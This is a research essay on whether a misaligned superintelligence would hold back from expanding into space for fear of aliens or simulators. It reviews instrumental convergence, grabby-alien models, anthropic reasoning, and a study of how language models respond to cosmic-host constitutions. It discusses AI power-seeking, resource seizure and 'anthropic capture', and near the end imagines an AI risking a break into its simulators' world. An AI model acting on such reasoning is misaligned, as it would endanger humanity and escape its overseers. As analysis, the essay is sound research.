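# Would a misaligned superintelligence hold back to avoid provoking cosmic powers?

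## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The restraint argument responds to a speculative worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and space. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, might spread from Earth to other stars and take over their matter and energy. A stronger power with an interest in that territory might strike back, and humanity might suffer along with the AI or in its place. According to the restraint argument, any AI capable of such an expansion would foresee the retaliation and limit itself to avoid it, whatever its goals. If so, misalignment, the failure to give an AI the goals its makers intended, would add little to this particular danger.

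The worry predates its application to AI. In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman considered extraterrestrials who value civilizations for their own sake. Such beings would ordinarily want humanity to survive, but they might destroy it pre-emptively if they saw its rapid expansion as a threat to other civilizations and doubted that humans would change course. They would be most likely to strike early, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads.

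*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) replaces the expanding civilization with an AI. Its example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns all the matter it can reach into them. Miller and Turchin write that if aliens are already watching Earth in secret, the aliens are unlikely to let humans build such an AI, and might stop them peacefully or by annihilating everyone. Neither work gives a probability for its scenario.

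The post by Miller and Turchin also contains an early form of the reply. They propose broadcasting a warning to the stars, partly for its effect on the AI. The faster an AI could expand after taking over Earth, the more risk of destruction it will accept in attempting the takeover, so anything that slows its expansion makes the takeover less attractive. In the discussion of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the plan compared it to shouting out of an open window that Jack is in the room and about to kill you. Jack then has to consider that police might be outside. Miller and Turchin expect the broadcast to have only a slight effect on the AI. The restraint argument is bolder, since it requires the AI to take possible cosmic powers into account without a broadcast, and to do so reliably almost whatever its goals are.

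### The cosmic host and the cosmic powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the fullest account of who might be out there. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, uses the name "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, that of everything that exists. He thinks there probably is one, because there are several separate ways for it to exist:

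- Our world may be a computer simulation, in which case at least one simulator exists.
- The universe may be infinite, or so large that advanced civilizations are statistically likely somewhere in it. Bostrom is much less confident about the part we can observe, and calls it arguably unlikely that extraterrestrial civilizations exist there.
- There may be many universes, as some theories of cosmic inflation and string theory suggest.
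- A god or gods may exist.

He adds that humans might themselves create a member of the host, by building a superintelligence.

The worry about retaliation depends on cosmic powers, a narrower category than the cosmic host. Cosmic powers are agents strong enough to destroy or confine an AI from Earth, whether older civilizations, their AIs, or simulators of our world. A civilization in another universe, or too far away for its ships ever to arrive, may belong to the host and still be unable to physically affect anything here. Bostrom allows for regions that no member of the host can physically reach. The host could influence these regions at most indirectly, by predicting how their inhabitants behave and treating things those inhabitants care about elsewhere in the cosmos accordingly. An infinite universe therefore makes a host close to certain but adds little to the chance that a fleet will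 reach Earth. Simulators, by contrast, presumably have access to every part of the world they run, though the purpose of the simulation might require them not to intervene.

Bostrom also suggests there may be cosmic norms, standards of conduct that the host expects others to follow, much as the Geneva Conventions set standards among states. These norms might arise because advanced civilizations come to want similar things, bargain with one another, or predict one another's choices and adjust to them. He does not assume that any of these processes would succeed. The host could be one unified being or a group whose members work at cross-purposes, and an AI facing such a group might find no single standard to obey.

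### Goals, survival and resources

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several definitions of misalignment. Some apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, others to unintended behaviour caused by a flaw in the system's objectives. Here, a misaligned superintelligence is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. This includes mild cases, such as Thorstad's example of an AI that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The restraint argument has to hold for far worse cases, in which the AI gives human survival almost no weight or wants something else far more. Because the definition compares an AI's goals only with its makers' intentions, a misaligned AI could still suit the cosmic host very well, and an aligned one could offend it.

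The orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent agent could have such goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent with any amount of that skill might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he can still plan flawlessly. This matters for deterrence because a threat works only on an agent that cares about what is threatened, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will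 care.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that the thesis applies to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It argues that these models acquire knowledge and values together, because they learn from human writing and select answers likely to satisfy their users, which generally have to be both factually correct and acceptable by human standards. Thorstad makes a similar point with an example. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for the right reasons.

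This is evidence about one way of making AI, and about a model's answers more than its conduct. It doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim, because that claim is about which minds are possible, not which ones a given training method tends to produce. If the critics are also right about superintelligence, misaligned AIs of the alarming kind would be rare, and the restraint argument would apply to few cases.

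A second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes some of an agent's behavior predictable even when its final goal is unknown. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one such aim, because an agent that still exists tomorrow can keep working toward its goal. For software that can copy itself, the survival of any particular machine matters less than the survival of the goal and of something that pursues it.

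An AI would also have reason to acquire resources, because with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Self-replicating probes would make resources very easy to acquire, since an AI that built and launched a single working probe could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

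Cosmic powers would break that last condition. Bostrom's picture of a sphere of probes spreading at some fraction of the speed of light assumes that the superintelligence has no serious rivals and that nobody else has a claim on the universe. He says that if an AI cannot rule out powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation, he adds, might have quite different reasons for acting, depending on its guesses about the simulators. An AI facing such powers has reason to be cautious in order to survive, but also reason to expand in order to gain resources. Expansion could help it survive too, because it could use the resources for backups and defences, whereas staying small to avoid alarming a watcher would make it easier for that watcher to destroy.

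Which of the two pulls is stronger depends on what the AI wants. A proof in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) helps to show this. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and asks what an agent with randomly drawn preferences would choose. Such agents favor power in many cases, but no complete ranking of situations by power can predict their choices every time. In a version of his counterexample with ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, with the other nine at 1/12 each.

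| What the agent values | Expected value of striking one outcome out | Expected value of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

How much risk an agent can rationally take depends on how easy it is to please. A superintelligence that would be content with most futures has good reason to avoid annihilation, while one that sees value only in a universe full of paperclips may decide to gamble for a better chance of getting it.

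Tarsney also finds that near-absolute power tempts most agents, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many powers. An AI that takes cosmic powers seriously is in a similar position.

Thorstad objects to the step from "useful" to "pursued". He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. He finds that the leading arguments fail to show that AIs would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. If he is right, the original worry shrinks, since an AI that does not seize power would not provoke anyone by doing so. But his objection does not support the restraint argument, which relies on the same kind of inference. If the usefulness of resources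 is not enough to conclude that an AI would seize them, the usefulness of survival is not enough to conclude that it would put survival first.

### Prudential and moral compliance

In the 2024 manuscript, Bostrom divides the reasons for respecting cosmic norms into prudential and moral ones. An agent has a prudential reason to comply if failing to do so would set back its own goals. A moral reason moves an agent only if it cares about acting rightly. In one of his examples, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who have all asked for the window to stay open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to impose your will. He also mentions the deeper possibilities that cosmic norms are part of what morality consists in, or that the host, knowing so much more than we do, is the better judge of moral truth.

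In an appendix, Bostrom applies the division to AI. He writes that superintelligences would presumably recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. They "may be expected to comply with cosmic norms" to the extent that the reasons are prudential, but to the extent that the reasons are moral, compliance "may depend on a superintelligence having intrinsic moral motivations".

The passage comes close to the restraint argument, but it supports only the prudential half. An argument meant to cover AIs with any goals cannot rely on moral reasons because, according to the orthogonality thesis, a misaligned superintelligence might understand what morality asks of it and be unmoved. With only prudential reasons, the AI would hold back only as far as it expected consequences. Similarly, a strong passenger who fears being thrown off the train will leave the window open until he believes the others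 are asleep. Bostrom sees a similar problem for humanity, whose prudential reasons may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed successor would no longer have.

In the usual version of the worry, the consequences fall on Earth. An AI that is indifferent to humans and has copies elsewhere would mind losing Earth only to the extent that it still needed the planet, so a prospect that terrifies its makers might not deter it. Bostrom's wording is conditional, and he does not try to show that the prudential reasons are strong or that they would bear on an AI's goals in particular.

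### The five premises

Spelled out, the restraint argument runs as follows.

1. The AI would recognise that expansion might provoke cosmic powers.
2. Restraint would serve the AI's goals better than open expansion, meaning fast settlement of space that others can see or that takes what they may claim.
3. The restraint it chose would satisfy the cosmic powers.
4. The AI would be able to carry that restraint out.
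5. An aligned AI would not be much safer in this respect.

The conclusion is that misalignment adds little to the risk of retaliation. Most of that risk would come from crude expansion, which is open expansion by a system that cannot foresee retaliation or cannot act on what it foresees. The next sections test the premises in this order.

The rest of the argument depends on recognition. The AI does not have to be sure that cosmic powers are watching, but it has to give the possibility enough weight to change its plans. Bostrom lends this step some support, since he expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the cosmic norms are. But even a superintelligence needs evidence to reason from, and the evidence for watchers may be thin.

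How much weight is enough depends on the AI's motive, which the second premise addresses. This premise requires that, for more or less any goal, concern for survival outweighs the desire for resources, so that the AI acts cautiously. That may well be true for a resource-satiable goal, one that a modest share of the available resources nearly fulfils. It is harder to show for a resource-hungry goal, which keeps gaining from every added resource.

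The third premise concerns the powers that might judge the AI. An AI that holds back out of prudence has an incentive to give up as little as it thinks it can get away with. The powers might want more than that, or they might object to something other than expansion, such as how the AI treats the people who made it. The fourth premise concerns control, because holding back achieves nothing if the AI's own copies, or a rival AI built nearby, go ahead anyway.

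Unlike the other four premises, the comparison with an aligned AI concerns how much greater the expected loss from retaliation would be if the AI were misaligned than if it were aligned. If the other four were certain, this difference would hardly matter, because a misaligned AI would provoke nobody and there would be almost no loss for alignment to prevent. But they are uncertain. If, for illustration, cosmic powers exist and each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, which is poor protection. Yet alignment might still not reduce the expected loss, if an aligned AI were just as likely to overlook the danger or mishandle it, with equally bad results. The restraint argument can therefore fail to reassure us about misaligned AI and still be right that alignment makes little difference.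 Bostrom calls it unclear how alignment would affect an AI's agreeableness to the cosmic host.

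## Checking whether the AI would recognise the danger

To recognise the danger, the AI must consider that cosmic powers might exist and object to its expansion, judge how likely that is, and learn what conduct would provoke them. It could do one of these well and the others badly.

A superintelligence could easily think of the danger of provoking cosmic powers, since humans already have. Kent (2011) suggested in *Too Damned Quiet?* that selection on a cosmic scale might wipe out species that advertise their existence, and that intelligent species might reasonably lean towards discretion whether or not the danger is real. An AI that learned from human writing would know such arguments, but a narrower system built only to copy itself and spread might never consider them.

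### What the AI could learn by reasoning

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to work out cosmic norms better than humans can, and infers that building one would extend the host's influence. Humans mostly lack the knowledge and motivation to follow cosmic norms, and have little power beyond one planet's surface. A superintelligence might be more able and more willing to take the norms into account. This is plausible if the norms arise because advanced minds predict one another's choices, since a better predictor could follow more of that reasoning.

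But an AI could do better than humans here and still know little. It might work out by thought alone how a community of civilizations would probably govern itself, without learning whether any such community exists within reach. Finding that out may require observation.

The content of the norms is also hard to deduce. Bostrom lists several ways influence over them might be divided among civilizations: equally, in proportion to the energy each one controls, or with extra weight for those that came first. If influence depends on energy, an AI has a reason to grab stars quickly, but if it depends on seniority, the AI might do better to wait for instructions. An AI that wanted to comply could therefore still cause offence by guessing wrong.

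### Loud civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the grabby aliens model, the best-known attempt to estimate from little evidence what alien civilizations exist. A grabby civilization expands fast, visibly changes the space it takes, and prevents civilizations like ours from arising there.

The model starts from the puzzle that humanity looks strangely early. Evolution on Earth seems to have passed through several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, the middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance of producing advanced life. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so unless their planets are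 unsuitable, most advanced life should appear long after today.

Grabby civilizations would explain this. Once they have filled the universe, nobody new can arise under an empty sky, so anyone who sees one must have arrived early.

To complete the model, Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from Earth's history, estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations by treating humanity's date as a typical date for one to begin, and infer the speed of expansion from our failure to see any such civilizations. They estimate that grabby civilizations appear about once per million galaxies, spread at more than half the speed of light, and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

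Civilizations could hold much of the universe and remain invisible to us, because a fast expander arrives soon after its own light. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) expresses this with the factor 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. Of all the places where a civilization could have begun expanding at a given past moment and be visible from Earth by now, a share *v*³ are close enough that it would already have reached us. Since nobody seems to have done so, we could see a civilization coming only from the remaining places. These make up 88 per cent of the total at half the speed of light, 27 per cent at nine-tenths, and only 3 per cent at 99 per cent. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence against very fast expanders, and better telescopes would not help much.

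An AI that accepted the grabby model would have little reason to fear an early attack. In one scenario, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, only about 1 in 100 grabby civilizations meets another within 19 million years of setting out. Non-grabby neighbours look unlikely too. Hanson and colleagues calculate that there would have to be more than 10,000 non-grabby civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. The ratio would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one that is active now, even if such civilizations last a million years on average.

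The model is a poor guide to hidden watchers, however, because its assumptions exclude the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens are nearby and deliberately leave us alone. The hard-steps reasoning is also disputed, so Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does without it and considers only how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave of machines, how fast the wave travels, and when the first could have started. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could have begun 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

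Such waves must therefore be extremely rare, or we live in a region they have not reached. Neither possibility suggests an immediate threat to an AI leaving Earth, provided that expanders leave no room for observers like us.

### Quiet civilizations

Magnus Vinding describes quiet expansionists, which spread as widely as grabby civilizations but make no changes that others can see from afar. They let life evolve inside their territory but stop any new civilization from becoming powerful enough to rival them. They could already be here, and they would be watching for rivals such as an AI preparing to settle the stars. If an AI from Earth faces a risk of alien retaliation soon after launch, something like this model is probably true.

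In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding considers why a civilization would expand so far and then hide, and gives most weight to the desire for information. A civilization that expects to meet other expanders one day would want to know what they might be like. It could run simulations, but these would be more accurate with data from planets where life actually evolved, and such planets may be scarce. Interfering with them would spoil the data by changing what the civilization was trying to study.

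Quiet expansionists might have other motives. They might be hiding from enemies, or from strangers whose intentions they don't know. If they span many stars, staying small and spread out might help them avoid internal conflict. They might also have settled into an arrangement in which nobody grabs territory openly, for fear that a coalition would take it back.

The obvious objection is that a single faction in any quiet civilization could break the silence by building structures around stars, which would make it visible across the universe. Vinding replies that an advanced civilization may be very good at keeping its members in line, and that the reasons for silence may be just as persuasive to a faction as to everyone else. If a small group did break away, a much larger and better-equipped majority could chase it down. Vinding also argues that civilizations don't all need to agree, because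 the first to spread through a region could impose silence on everyone who arose there later, perhaps across a billion light years, while loud civilizations flourished elsewhere.

These replies show that the model is coherent but give little evidence that it is true. The policing reply also assumes that a majority can find and catch defectors across enormous distances. To restrain its own copies, an AI from Earth would need the same ability.

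Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees that AI-run expansion would probably be quiet, but draws the opposite conclusion about whether anyone is here. He estimates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which is trivial for a civilization with industry in space. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star system within 100 light years. If some probes built a few more from local materials, they could spread across the galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Ivliev reasons that if even one old civilization within reach had done this, we should expect to find traces of it in or near the Solar System. We know of none, so he concludes that there probably was no such civilization.

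Our failure to find anything is weak evidence that nothing is there, because a 10-kilogram object among the asteroids would be very easy to miss, especially if its makers wanted to hide it.

Vinding puts rough numbers on this, and stresses that he holds them loosely. He gives a 10 per cent chance that some advanced civilization could have reached us by now, and a 10 per cent chance that it would keep a presence around Earth if it could, which makes 1 per cent overall. He then supposes that such visitors would have a 10 per cent chance of leaving no trace at all, and that without visitors we would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing truly unusual. If we have indeed seen nothing unusual, Bayes' rule gives

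(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Vinding accepts that a reasonable person might start from a figure a few orders of magnitude lower. An AI with the same evidence could thus arrive at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million without making an obvious mistake, and that difference could decide whether it holds back.

### Counting observers

Vinding also has an anthropic argument that would raise the probability. Anthropic reasoning draws inferences from the fact that we exist and find ourselves where we do. Unlike grabby expansionists, quiet ones allow young civilizations to arise in their territory, so a universe with more quiet expansionists contains more observers like us. The conclusion we can draw from this depends on which of two rules we accept.

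The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers like us they imply. Suppose we start out thinking two universes are equally likely, one where expanders are quiet and 100 young civilizations arise, and another where expanders are loud and leave room for only 40. Under SIA the odds become 100 to 40, so the quiet universe has a probability of about 71 per cent.

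Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. In this example, SSA leaves the odds at 50 to 50, because either universe would contain someone in our position. But it does affect how likely we are to be in each part of a mixed universe. Suppose, again for illustration, that loud expanders hold 40 per cent of space, quiet ones hold 30 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent is empty. If young civilizations can arise only in the quiet and empty regions, and are equally common in both, half of them live under quiet rule, and we should give even odds to being among them.

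The kind of universe SIA favours depends on whether expanders leave room for observers. Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours become more common in proportion to λ, the rate at which galaxies launch waves of machines. The share of space that the waves have not yet reached is *e*^(−*k*λ), where *k* is a constant set by their speed and the time they have had to spread. If observers arise only there, their number is proportional to λ*e*^(−*k*λ), which is greatest when *k*λ = 1. SIA therefore favours a universe in which the waves have filled 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of space. But if the expanders are quiet and let observers arise in their territory, the factor *e*^(−*k*λ) disappears. The number of observers then keeps rising with λ, and SIA favours a universe crowded with hidden powers.

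However, SIA supports large numbers of young civilizations, which need not mean large numbers of watchers. A universe in which civilizations are common but none ever leaves home would contain just as many observers like us, and no cosmic powers nearby. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favours higher ratios of non-grabby to grabby civilizations. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021), which also uses SIA, treats the fraction of human-stage civilizations that go on to expand as a separate unknown. If that fraction is tiny, the galaxy could be full of extinct and young civilizations. The anthropic argument makes quiet expansionists more probable than grabby ones or an almost lifeless universe, but not more probable than a universe in which every civilization fails to expand.

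Philosophers have not agreed on either rule, and Kipping points out that there is no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning. A superintelligence might find one, but until it did, its estimate of the danger would depend partly on a question that astronomical observations could not settle.

### Simulators

Simulators raise the same difficulty even more strongly, since a good simulation would look like an ordinary world from the inside. Bostrom gives an example of how much can depend on background assumptions. A quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator comes into existence, and if it does, it runs a vast number of simulations of situations like ours. If there is only one world and we don't accept SIA, we should put the chance that we are simulated at about 50 per cent. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen in different branches, and nearly all observers in our situation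 are simulated. Accepting SIA has a similar effect even if there is only one world, because the outcome with the simulator contains far more observers like us. So two AIs could agree about every observation and still disagree about whether simulators are a remote possibility or almost certain to exist.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might behave as it expects the simulators to want, in the hope of reward or for fear of being switched off. He calls this "anthropic capture". It can work even if the simulators don't exist. A young superintelligence has special reason to wonder whether it is simulated, because an AI confined to one planet would take much less computing power to simulate than one that had spread across galaxies. Advanced civilizations could run huge numbers of these smaller simulations, so an AI about to leave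 its planet might conclude that most minds in its position are simulated.

The possibility of being in a simulation is the best reason to expect a highly intelligent AI to be cautious, because it doesn't depend on evidence of alien life and the AI can't rule it out by exploring. But the AI would still have to guess what the simulators want. They might be testing whether it holds back, or they might want to watch it expand. If it considers these equally likely and the rewards equally large, the possibility of simulators gives it no reason to prefer either course. Bostrom also mentions simulations set to run until someone builds a superintelligence. An AI in one of those would gain nothing from restraint, because the simulation would end once the AI was built.

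### From intelligence to caution

The restraint argument requires greater intelligence to make an AI more careful, but it could make the AI less careful. A superintelligence could search the Solar System far more thoroughly than humans have, and look for faint signs of activity around nearby stars. Suppose, for illustration, that its search would find hidden probes four times out of five if they were there. If it found nothing, Vinding's probability of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 5,000. After enough such searches, the AI may reasonably decide that the danger is negligible.

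An AI that searches for watchers, finds none and expands will often be right that nobody is near, and so will provoke nobody. But the search could miss watchers who are hiding. Any who can hide from a superintelligence are presumably very advanced, so the search is least reliable for the watchers it would be most dangerous to provoke. The AI must also be willing to delay its expansion while it looks, and delay has disadvantages of its own.

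Knowledge can also remove the prudential reasons that depend on uncertainty. Bostrom compares acting on such reasons to choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's position in the world. Someone who might turn out to be weak has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, but loses that reason if they learn they are strong. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the strongest power in its region has a similar reason to favour mutual restraint, which disappears if it learns that its neighbours are all at the level of bacteria.

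An AI's abilities may also be uneven. An engineer can test a probe and fix what breaks, but nobody can test whether SIA is correct, and an AI that provokes a cosmic power gets no second attempt. The computer engineer Wei Dai has long warned that AI might advance faster in technology than in philosophy. Such an AI could know how to settle a galaxy before it knew how to estimate the chance that the galaxy belongs to someone, and it would still count as a crude expander for the purposes of this report.

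An AI that took the danger seriously might arm itself rather than hold back. In a 2022 blog post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson imagines young grabby civilizations that worry about wars with neighbours they have not yet met. They would have to decide how frightened to be long before they knew anything about those neighbours. He fears that many would tax themselves heavily and move huge resources to their borders to prepare for a war that might never come.

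A superintelligence with a broad understanding of the world would thus almost certainly think of cosmic powers and give them some probability above zero. The size of that probability is much less clear, because it depends on disputed philosophy and on evidence that may not exist. The first premise of the restraint argument is most plausible for an AI that would change its plans over a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less, and it looks doubtful for one that would hold back only if the probability were higher.

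### Tests on language models

Current AI systems offer a little evidence about how machines reason on such questions. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a research project whose main results date from March 2026, tested whether language models would side with a cosmic host if their instructions gave them reason to. The researcher first had AI systems draft "constitutions", sets of principles to include in a model's instructions. One version set the confidence that a cosmic host exists at 10 per cent, and another at 90 per cent. The models then responded to 30 invented dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, choosing each time between an answer that favoured human welfare, one that favoured reducing suffering, and one that favoured cosmic norms. Most models answered the full set three times under each condition.

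Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 family responded most strongly. Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18 per cent of the time without a constitution. This rose to 35 per cent with the 90 per cent version and fell by 15 points with the 10 per cent version. Gemini 3 Flash moved even further towards the cosmic answer under the 90 per cent version. Anthropic's Claude models moved less under that version. Sonnet 4.5 shifted towards the cosmic answer by 10 points, Opus 4.5 by four and Opus 4.6 by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from it.

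Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It instructed the model to choose as if it were setting a policy for many similar agents. For several models, this changed the share of cosmic answers more than the 90 per cent version did.

| Model | With 90% confidence in a host | With policy reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
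| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct (an open model) | +7 points | +20 points |

This result counts against prudence as the explanation. If models gave the cosmic answer because they feared a powerful host, removing the host from the instructions should have made that answer rarer. Another possible explanation is that the 90 per cent version also told models to prioritise preventing severe suffering, which led some of them away from the cosmic answer.

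The project also had models discuss Bostrom's manuscript with copies of themselves. The models tended to converge on restraint: avoid broadcasting and aggressive expansion, and develop inwardly before reaching outwards. But Bostrom's text recommends modesty and cooperation, so they may have been echoing what they had just read. They also had trouble deciding what restraint meant. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro given the whole manuscript ended up disagreeing about whether a civilization should make itself visible or hide. One warned that an AI trained to expect a polite universe might announce itself to a hostile one.

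In panel discussions between models from different companies, Gemini 3 Pro made a more basic mistake. Its constitution put confidence in the host at roughly 10 per cent, but it insisted that the figure was 90. The other two models quoted the correct passage, and in one of the two runs it accused them of imagining a more comfortable document. The error did not recur in later attempts and may have been specific to that model. Still, the model got wrong a probability it had been given in writing, and estimating one from astronomical observations would be far harder.

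The samples are small. With 30 dilemmas, a change of 3 points means a different answer to about one of them. AI systems also wrote the dilemmas, often drawing on the kind of fiction found in the models' training data. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro during the work, and its successor moved less towards the cosmic answer under the 90 per cent constitution.

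More importantly, the experiments gave the models a level of confidence in the host, so the models only had to act on it. A superintelligence would have to work out its own level of confidence, which is the hardest part of recognising the danger. The project has since added two strategic games, Stag Hunt and Simulation Stakes, to test whether the constitutions change how models play as well as which answers they pick.

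## Checking whether restraint would serve its goals

An AI that thinks cosmic powers might exist still has to decide whether holding back would serve its goals. That depends on how likely an attack is, how much the AI would have to give up to avoid one, and how much that loss would matter to it.

### A model of the choice

Let *p* be the chance that open expansion leads to the AI's destruction, and *q* the chance that the AI perishes even if it holds back. Let *k* be the share of the reachable resources that restraint leaves it. Destruction has a value of 0 and secure possession of everything a value of 1. For an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, open expansion has an expected value of 1 − *p* and restraint an expected value of *k*(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if

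*k*(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose the AI could make itself perfectly safe by giving up a tenth of its resources, so that *k* = 0.9 and *q* = 0. With a proportional goal, it should hold back only if *p* is above 10 per cent. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, keeping nine-tenths of them preserves √0.9, or about 95 per cent, of the value, so the threshold drops to about 5 per cent. If the AI wants only one galaxy, it loses nothing it values by giving up a tenth of the universe, so any positive *p* is enough to justify holding back.

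The powers might demand much more than a tenth. The next table gives the risk above which each kind of AI should hold back, still assuming that restraint is perfectly safe. The last row uses the estimate in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

| What the AI keeps | Proportional goal | Square-root goal | Goal that one galaxy satisfies |
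|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | any risk |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | any risk |
| 10% | 90% | 68% | any risk |
| One galaxy | 99.999999995% | 99.9993% | any risk |

Even the square-root AI would rather face almost certain destruction than stay in the Milky Way, if staying were the only way to be safe. An AI would therefore be cautious only if it were nearly satisfied with whatever the powers would let it keep, and diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that.

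These thresholds are high compared with the probabilities in the previous section. If the AI put *p* at 1 in 1,000, Vinding's rough figure for hidden visitors, it would give up at most 0.1 per cent of its resources for safety with a proportional goal, and 0.2 per cent with a square-root goal. Even 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because visitors who exist might not object, or might not manage to destroy the AI. Simulators could raise *p* if the AI thought they were likely to exist and knew what they disliked.

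The AI could also take any share in between, rather than choosing only between everything and a fixed limit. Suppose the danger rises in proportion to the share it takes, reaching an 80 per cent chance of destruction if it takes everything. An AI that values resources in proportion to its share does best by taking 62.5 per cent and accepting a 50 per cent chance of destruction. An AI that values them by the square root of its share takes about 42 per cent and accepts a one in three chance. Both hold back out of prudence but still run a large risk of destruction. If taking everything carried only a 40 per cent chance of destruction, the first AI would take everything.

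Valuing destruction at zero is a simplification too. If the AI expects some colonies to survive an attack with half its resources, the threshold for the proportional goal doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The threshold falls if the powers could do something the AI considers worse than destroying it, such as using its captured factories to work against its goal. If that outcome were as bad for the AI as full possession is good, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

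### Satiable and hungry goals

Bostrom tests how easily resources satisfy a set of values by comparing one galaxy for certain with a 1 per cent chance of a hundred galaxies. Most people would much rather have the certain galaxy, so he calls human values quite resource-satiable. An agent that values galaxies in proportion to their number would be indifferent between the two, and would gamble if the chance rose to 1.1 per cent. Bostrom thinks a new AI's cooperativeness probably matters more to the cosmic host than the direction of its goals, and that cooperativeness depends partly on how satiable those goals are. He adds that giving a superintelligence a highly satiable goal might be technically easier than fully aligning it with human wishes.

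It isn't obvious which kind of goal a misaligned AI would have. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, considers AIs that want as many copies of a particular genome as possible, up to some maximum *n*. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough for all the copies it wants. If *n* is about as many as the universe could hold, the AI prefers the gamble.

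An AI whose maximum is far beyond what the universe could hold might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. Its best plan would then be to survive and do experiments, and having twice as many galaxies wouldn't make it twice as likely to discover new physics. Salamon suggests that many possible AI systems would be fairly cautious for reasons like these. But an AI driven by tiny chances of enormous gains is hard to predict. It might equally decide that a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking into the simulators' world was worth annoying them.

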